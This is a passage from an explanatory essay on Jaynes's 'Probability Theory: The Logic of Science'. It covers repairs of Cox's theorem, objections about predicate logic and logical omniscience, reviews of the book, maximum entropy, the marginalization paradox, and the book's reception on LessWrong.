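Terenin and Draper's own repair allows finite problems. They require that if the robot can reason about a problem, it can also reason about repetitions of it, combining their plausibilities with the same rule F. The robot can then obtain plausibilities as small as one likes by considering long runs of sixes on a die, and plausibilities close to certainty by negating those propositions. They also assume a form of continuity for infinite sequences of propositions. Combining plausibilities in this way treats the repetitions as independent of one another. The repair also makes Jaynes's argument rely on repeated trials, the basis of the frequentist view he opposed.

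Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, do not assume continuity. They require that rescaling a plausibility, say from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 100, rescales the result in proportion. This excludes Halpern's F, but it assumes nearly everything they needed to prove. If F(x, y) is proportional to x, and F(1, y) is y because 1 stands for certainty, then F(x, y) = xy.

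The most thorough repair starts again without Cox's equations. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. He has four requirements, each of which preserves a feature of ordinary propositional logic:

- Replacing a premise or a question with a logically equivalent one changes nothing.
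- Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes nothing.
- Adding a consistent premise that shares no symbols with the problem changes nothing.
- If A implies B on the given premise, but B does not imply A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

Van Horn proves from these four requirements that plausibilities must behave like fractions between 0 and 1. The probability of A given a premise is the number of possible cases in which both are true, divided by the number in which the premise is true. Laplace used this ratio to define probability, and Van Horn derives it as a theorem. He also shows that the requirements are compatible, since this ratio satisfies all of them. Jaynes had left open whether anyone could prove his own rules consistent.

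Van Horn illustrates the counting with three boxes of two drawers each. One box has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver in both, and one has a coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. Six ways of filling all three boxes fit what you saw, and in four of them the second box's other drawer also holds gold, so the chance of finding gold there is 2/3. Counting only the possible contents of the second box would give 1/2.

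Counting all cases equally seems to conflict with the unequal probabilities that scientists routinely use. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected equal counting for a related reason. With nothing else in the premise, the probability that the next ball is red stays at 1/2 even after a hundred red balls in a row, so the robot never learns from experience. Van Horn replies that the premise must include whatever connects past and future. For instance, one can describe a machine that makes one bad widget in six by giving every widget six hidden states, one of which makes it bad. The reply works, but the theorem then fixes the robot's probabilities only after someone has written down the hidden states. Van Horn also leaves open whether every kind of background information can be put in this form, and he extends the result to infinite problems only in part.

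Work that only uses Cox's theorem tends to ignore all this. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) summarizes Cox's assumptions as real numbers, agreement with classical logic where there is certainty, and consistency between different ways of reasoning to the same conclusion. Halpern's example satisfies all three. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on standards of proof in court, relies on Cox and Jaynes for the claim that any system meeting "basic coherence requirements" can be mapped onto probabilities. Research on the foundations continues in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026), which contrasts its own derivation for finite domains with the Cox–Jaynes tradition.

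### Why a single number?

Even a repaired version of Cox's theorem still assumes (I), that a plausibility is a single real number. Some critics want only an ordering, in which some pairs of propositions may not be comparable. Jaynes answers them in Appendix A on what Van Horn calls pragmatic grounds. He also says in Chapter 1 that theories based only on comparison have turned out to be neither simpler nor more general.

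Others would measure belief with two numbers instead of one. Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, argued that how strongly a person believes A does not determine how strongly they doubt it, since someone with no evidence may do little of either. His example is life around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are life and no life, treating them as equally likely gives life a probability of 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, the same method gives 1/3, so the same ignorance seems to produce two answers.

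Van Horn's 2003 guide gives a reply that he believes, but could not confirm, came from Jaynes. Anyone who lists the three possibilities knows that life needs planets, which the list of two does not mention. The states of knowledge differ, so the probabilities may differ too. This removes the contradiction, but someone who really is ignorant still doesn't know which list to use. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and have not agreed on one.

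The robot needs no second number to record how much evidence lies behind a probability, because its plausibilities conditional on further evidence already reflect this. An untested coin and one that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses both have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next. If the robot starts with a uniform prior for each coin's tendency to land heads, three heads in a row raise the probability to 0.8 for the first coin but only to about 0.501 for the second.

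### Which logic does probability extend?

The writer David Chapman objects that Jaynes extended only part of logic, because probability theory extends propositional logic but not predicate logic. Propositional logic takes whole statements as its units and covers how "and", "or" and "not" combine them. Predicate logic also covers the parts of a statement, including objects, their properties, and the words "all" and "some". Chapman argues that most serious reasoning needs predicate logic.

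The robot represents "every widget in the box is bad" and "widget 7 is bad" as two letters, A and B. Nothing in the product or sum rule connects them, so a person has to tell the robot that A implies B. Jaynes misses this difficulty when he discusses predicate logic in Chapter 1, under the heading "Nitpicking". He regards its symbols as abbreviations for phrases like "for all" and "there is a", so he thinks anyone writing plain English already has all the predicate logic they need.

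This is easy for a box of fifty widgets, because "every widget is bad" can be written as fifty statements joined by "and". A law about infinitely many things is harder. Jaynes would calculate for a finite number and then let it grow. But suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior for the fraction of bad widgets and finds that the first m are all bad. The probability that the next n will also be bad is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows, however large m is. The robot could never come to believe a universal law this way unless someone gave the law its own nonzero prior probability.

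So Chapman seems right about what the theorem covers, and Van Horn's 2017 result is explicitly about propositional logic. Propositional logic is still a substantial part of logic, and it is enough for problems like the widget test once a person has set them up. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) works in the opposite direction. It starts from modern mathematical probability and looks for the inductive logic behind it, using first-order predicate logic as the model. Other critics doubt that classical logic is the right one to extend. A commenter on the blog post *probability theory does not extend logic* argues that a single number looks like a bad idea for intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every proposition is either true or false. Jaynes had excluded that case when he specified what the robot could reason about.

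### Equivalences that nobody has proved

Jaynes holds that propositions with the same truth value are equally plausible, and calls this "the most primitive axiom of plausible reasoning." He applies it even when proving two propositions equivalent takes "immense mathematical labor." Taken strictly, the axiom requires the robot to know every logical consequence of what it knows. A person asked whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7 would sensibly say the chance is one in ten, but the strict robot must assign a probability of 0 or 1.

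Van Horn's 2003 guide restricts the requirement to propositional logic, where a computer can always determine whether two statements are equivalent. This may not help much in practice, because the obvious method is to check every combination of true and false, and 300 basic propositions have about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Jaynes's wording also allows a milder reading, since he says that two propositions count as equivalent "once it is established, by any means". Under this reading, the robot could give them different plausibilities until it found the proof. Mathematicians treat conjectures this way, and Jaynes admired Pólya for describing it. But until it found the proof, the robot would be violating the rules of Chapter 2, which don't specify what numbers it should use while it is still calculating.

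Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is one attempt to fill that gap. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Instead of full consistency, they require that no betting strategy a computer can run quickly can win unlimited amounts against these probabilities while risking only a limited loss. The probabilities become consistent in the limit, but at any finite time they may violate the sum rule.

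## What did reviewers, other Bayesians and later readers make of it?

The scientists who reviewed the book mostly liked it, and most also commented on its combative tone. The astrophysicist Andrew Jaffe, writing in Science in 2003, called it a polemic. He thought Jaynes was venting decades of resentment at orthodox statisticians, but that the conceptual points behind the attacks were often right.

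Jaffe used a measurement to explain the dispute between Bayesian and orthodox statistics. Suppose astronomers report the expansion rate of the universe as 72 ± 3, in the usual units. Most people take this to mean that the true rate is probably between 69 and 75, but only a Bayesian calculation justifies that reading. An orthodox result means that if the true rate were 72, a certain share of repeated experiments would give answers in that range. Jaffe thought most scientists were "closeted Bayesians" who read such results the Bayesian way whatever their training. His main complaint was that Jaynes often started on a promising idea and did not work it out. For example, Jaynes sets up the Bayesian method for comparing models, which Jaffe considered among the most useful and least familiar parts of the theory, but gives no example that fully illustrates it.

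Diaconis called the book "the best introduction to Bayesian statistics that I know", though many places in it made him want to yell at Jaynes. While finishing a paper on coin tossing, he found that Jaynes had anticipated several of his points. Baierlein disagreed with only a handful of assertions in more than 600 pages. But he doubted the book would work as a textbook, because it is not concise enough, or as a reference for busy researchers, because the preliminaries take too long. He recommended it to curious graduate students and to professors on sabbatical.

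The engineer Tommaso Toffoli wrote the American Scientist review. In a longer version, *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot* (2004), he compared the robot to two other imaginary devices. James Clerk Maxwell invented his demon to draw attention to issues in thermodynamics, and Alan Turing invented his machine to discuss thought without "too much human baggage". Toffoli thought the robot served a similar purpose in the argument over whether probabilities are subjective. He also thought the polemics had lost some of their purpose by 2004, because the Bayesians had won and younger students did not know there had been a dispute.

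William Faris reviewed the book in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society. In the extract on Cambridge University Press's page, he says it is worth dipping into "if only for vivid expressions of opinion". Jaffe, Diaconis, Baierlein and Toffoli all had some sympathy for Bayesian statistics, so their reviews are poor evidence of how committed frequentists received the book. The sharpest technical criticism came from people who worked on Bayesian methods.

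### Objective and subjective Bayesians

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as the odds at which a person is willing to bet. He required only that the bets be coherent, meaning that no opponent can combine them into a certain loss. Two coherent people with the same information may therefore still disagree, which Jaynes rules out because (IIIc) requires equivalent states of knowledge to give equivalent plausibilities. In a passage that Toffoli quotes, Jaynes accepts that probabilities are "subjective" in the sense that they represent human information, but calls them "objective" because the information determines them, regardless of anyone's personality or hopes.

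Jaynes once believed that his views were close to de Finetti's, but he reports in his preface that "little more than a loose philosophical agreement" was left, and he blames de Finetti's treatment of infinite sets. De Finetti allowed a probability distribution in which every whole number is equally probable. Each number must then have probability zero, although together they have probability one. Jaynes wanted to start from a finite set and specify how it grows. The share of even numbers approaches 1/2 if we add numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but 1/3 if we add two odd numbers for every even one. He therefore thought that "What is the probability that an integer is even?" has no answer until someone specifies how to take the limit.

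Jaffe defended the objective position by saying that probabilities are always conditional on information. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How would you write a better "Probability theory, the logic of science"?* similarly argued that if two people have different priors, they must have different information, or one of them has made a mistake. This works only if there is a method for turning information into a prior. Jaffe thought Jaynes's methods were "far from universally applicable", and he added that data do not always overwhelm the prior in real problems. When they don't, the choice of method affects the answer.

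### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's best-known method is maximum entropy. Of the probability distributions that fit what is known, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, because that one requires the fewest further assumptions. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain a distribution leaves you. It is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable.

Suppose all you know about a die is that its average score is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have this average. One gives probability 1/2 each to a 4 and a 5, but it rules out the other four faces without any reason, and its entropy is only 1 bit. The maximum is about 2.33 bits, and the distribution that reaches it makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below:

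| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Toffoli argued that any other choice would throw away information or assume information you do not have. The physicist David Hestenes admired the approach even more, and in *Papers on Probability, Statistics, and Statistical Physics* (1984), his review of Jaynes's collected papers, he recommended the collection above all others to every physicist.

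Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that the rule conflicts with probability theory. In the die example, maximum entropy gives every face 1/6 before the robot learns the average, so the probability of "3 or 4" is 1/3. By the product and sum rules, this must equal the mean of the probabilities the robot might assign to "3 or 4" after learning the average, weighted by how probable it considers each possible average. But maximum entropy makes that later probability 1/3 only if the average is 3.5, and smaller for any other average (0.28 if the average is 4.5). The mean can therefore be 1/3 only if the robot is certain in advance that the average will be 3.5, although it supposedly knows nothing about the die.

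Defenders of the rule replied that "the expected score is 4.5" is a constraint on the robot's own probabilities, not a proposition about the die. On this view, the robot cannot assign it a probability beforehand, so the calculation cannot begin. This reply avoids the contradiction but leaves unclear what the robot has learned.

If the robot has learned the average of 20,000 recorded throws, it has learned an ordinary proposition, and Bayes's theorem applies. Suppose it began by treating every possible sequence of throws as equally probable. Then, given an average of 4.5, the probability that any particular one of those throws was a six is almost exactly the 0.347 in the table. Friedman and Shimony's conclusion also no longer looks absurd, because a robot that treats all sequences alike is almost certain beforehand that the average will be close to 3.5. But, as with Carnap's hundred red balls,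 the robot learns nothing about the next throw and still gives a six a probability of 1/6. To learn that the die is loaded, it needs a prior over the ways a die can be loaded, and the average alone does not supply one.

In conversation, Jaynes put less weight on maximum entropy than some of his followers did. Diaconis worried that "automatic priors" keep people from putting what they know into numbers, and he raised this with Jaynes, who had attended a week of Diaconis's lectures. Jaynes agreed that one should build one's knowledge into the prior and "save max ent for filling in at the end". This is a sensible way to use the rule. It also leaves most of the prior to the judgment of whoever decides what counts as knowledge, which is closer to the subjective school than Jaynes usually sounds.

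### The marginalization paradox

Jaynes had a longer and angrier dispute with the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek about priors for quantities that could be any positive number. One seemingly natural way to express ignorance about such a quantity is to spread probability evenly from zero to infinity. The total is then infinite instead of 1, so statisticians call the prior improper. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (2007) explains that the objective approach may be untenable if nobody can use improper priors consistently, because objective Bayesians typically use them to represent ignorance.

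Stone and Dawid published an example in 1972, which can be told with two lamps. Someone measures how long each lamp burns, using a clock that runs at an unknown speed. Call the times x and y, and assume that both follow exponential distributions. The question is how many times longer the second lamp lasts on average than the first. Call this number θ. The speed of the clock affects both times equally, so it cancels out of the ratio z = y/x, and the probability density of z depends only on θ:

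θ/(θ + z)².

Two Bayesians, B1 and B2, share a proper prior for θ. B1 knows both times and also needs a prior for the second lamp's failure rate as measured on this clock. B1 knows almost nothing about that rate, so uses the uniform improper prior. Averaging over the rate then multiplies B1's prior for θ by θ/(θ + z)³. B2 knows only z and multiplies the prior by θ/(θ + z)².

Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probabilities, and the lamps burn for the same time, so z = 1. B2 gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.61, and B1 gives it 0.80. The actual times don't justify the disagreement, because B1's answer depends only on z, just as B2's does. Dawid, Stone and Zidek blamed the improper prior, and in 1973 they offered a proof that the conflict could not arise with a proper one.

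At the start of Chapter 15, Jaynes describes a paradox as just "an error out of control". In a draft of the chapter, *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, he answers that B1 and B2 are solving different problems. B1 has prior information about the failure rate and B2 does not, so they have no reason to agree. They do agree, and both get 0.61, if B1's prior is proportional to 1 divided by the rate, which is Jeffreys's prior for a quantity that only sets a scale. Jaynes took this as proof that Jeffreys's prior represents complete ignorance of a scale.

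Jaynes also attacked the 1973 proof. With a proper prior for the rate, B1's answer depends on x as well as z, so B2 has no grounds for ignoring x. Jaynes concluded that "B2 cannot play his game at all", whereas the proof had concluded that the two would agree. He credited the statistician D. A. S. Fraser with noticing this in the published discussion of the 1973 paper.

Dawid, Stone and Zidek replied to the online draft in 1996 and returned to the subject after the book came out. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, they regretted using the word "paradox", because it suggests that someone with enough time could explain the problem away, and said they preferred "inconsistency". They also offered to accept many increasingly large bets against anyone who used B1's probabilities.

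They would win these bets. Among pairs of lamps with z close to 1, θ is 1 in 61% of cases, whatever the speed of the clock. Someone using B1's figure would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar in those cases, and at that price would lose about 19 cents a ticket on average. Jaynes's appeal to different information does not help here. Knowing something about the clock could raise the probability of θ = 1 for some values of x, but would have to lower it for others to keep the average at 0.61, whereas B1 gives 0.80 for every x.

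Jaynes allowed an improper prior only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and Stone and colleagues show that the limit can be taken in two ways. One can replace B1's uniform prior with a proper one that slopes gently downward, then make it progressively flatter. If x stays fixed, the answer approaches B1's. But a flatter prior makes high failure rates, and therefore short burning times, more probable. If x is instead the data expected under each prior, the answer never settles near B1's. A sequence that approaches Jeffreys's prior leads to B2's answer either way.

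Later papers mostly agree on where the reasoning goes wrong. According to *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), the faulty step is to conclude that because B1's answer does not depend on x, it must also be the right answer for someone who knows only z. This step is valid for ordinary probabilities, but for improper ones it also requires that the range of z can be divided into a list of pieces that each have finite weight. In this example, every interval of z has infinite weight. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) treats the example as a reductio ad absurdum of applying all the ordinary rules to improper distributions. *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* reports that the paradox disappears if one interprets improper inferences as probability limits, which concern the data one should expect. But it says only that "one might have hoped" a consistent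 foundation for objective Bayesianism would follow.

Jaynes was therefore right that B2's shortcut is not a rule of probability and that improper priors must be treated as limits of proper ones. But his own test holds the data fixed, so B1's answer passes it even though betting on that answer loses money.

### Randomized methods

Jaynes also disliked randomization. Chapter 17 has a section called "The Folly of Randomization", and Jaffe quotes Jaynes's view that for every randomized method there is "a nonrandomized way that yields better results, but requires more thinking". Jaffe considered this "simply off the mark", and ironic because Markov chain Monte Carlo, a randomized method, had done much to make Bayesian statistics popular.

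Diaconis noted that Jaynes never mentions the Gibbs sampler, a method for Bayesian calculations with many unknowns, but did not think this was a disaster, since newer books cover such methods. These calculations require adding up probabilities over all combinations of the unknowns' values. Twenty unknowns with ten possible values each have 10^20 combinations, too many to check one by one. A Markov chain Monte Carlo program instead takes a random walk through the combinations, designed so that in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The program estimates the probability of a hypothesis by counting how often the walk lands on combinations where the hypothesis is true. The Gibbs sampler is a version of this method that changes one unknown at a time.

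Jaynes's maxim is plausible for small problems. For example, evenly spaced points usually give a better estimate of the area under a smooth curve than the same number of random ones. The maxim may also hold in principle for large problems, since a random choice gives the robot no information about the question. But Jaynes says in the maxim that the better, nonrandom method takes more thinking, and with twenty unknowns that may be more than anyone can do. The robot has no limit on its thinking, which may be why Jaynes underestimated random sampling.

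### The mind projection fallacy and the rationalists

Online readers took up a different part of the book, the "mind projection fallacy", Jaynes's term for the mistake of treating one's own thoughts as properties of the outside world. In one form, people take something they have imagined, such as a probability, to be a real property of an object. In the other, they take their own ignorance as a sign that nature itself is undetermined. Suppose a tossed coin has landed and someone is covering it. The probability of heads is 1/2 for people who haven't seen the coin and 0 or 1 for anyone who peeked, although the coin is the same for all of them.

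Jaynes believed that physicists made the second mistake about quantum theory. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) recalled hearing J. Robert Oppenheimer lecture at Berkeley and trying hard, but failing, to follow his arguments for the theory as rational ones. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) claimed that many paradoxes become "simple platitudes" once we stop treating probabilities as physically real. He expected that within a century every schoolchild would know the true causes of events at the atomic scale. It is a mistake to conclude that nothing determines an event just because we cannot predict it, but recognizing this does not support his prediction, because the event may still be undetermined.

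Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on reasoning became core reading on the forum LessWrong, took the idea of the mind projection fallacy from Jaynes and credited him. His example, in a 2008 essay, was the old science fiction covers on which a monster carries off a beautiful woman. The artist finds her attractive and assumes that her attractiveness is a property any creature would notice. Members of this online community call themselves rationalists, and many treat Bayes's theorem as a standard for thinking in general. The biased review opens with the tagline of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with them, which gives the theorem and adds that "all the rest is commentary".

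LessWrong members also formed a book club to read Jaynes, with 57 participants at the start. One of them asked whether the desiderata lacked a rule for unrelated events. Suppose the robot gives rain in Michigan a probability of 40% and an England win in the World Cup 25%, and treats them as unrelated. The participant wondered whether a rule should keep England's chances the same if rain becomes more probable. Another participant answered by imagining 100 possible worlds. Both things happen in 10 of them, only rain in 30, only an England win in 15, and neither in 45. Clouds over Michigan make all the dry worlds less probable by the same factor, so England's chances stay at 25%. But if the robot learns that at least one of the two things will happen, it rules out the 45 worlds with neither, and England's chances rise to 25 in 55. The robot needs no extra rule, because what it has learned determines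 whether England's chances change.

Another participant warned that modern readers might mistake the robot for a practical AI design. No known method can quickly keep its plausibilities consistent in every case, but people can learn from the robot without building it. Someone objected that approximate Bayesian programs work well on problems of a reasonable size. The participant who gave the warning agreed, but said that Jaynes's phrase "quite literally real" applied only to the robot's separate operations. Similarly, a program that lists every provable theorem is easy to write but useless for finding a particular proof.

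One LessWrong member with a mathematical background found the book valuable but extremely frustrating. Jaynes made claims about pure mathematics that this reader knew were wrong, which made it hard to trust his attacks on statistics and thermodynamics, subjects the reader knew less about. The reader also asked why people on LessWrong recommended the book without any warning. A 2010 review on the Bayesian Investor Blog praised Jaynes for replacing ad hoc rules with rigorous logic, but predicted that most people would use only small parts of the book because it is so hard to understand fully.
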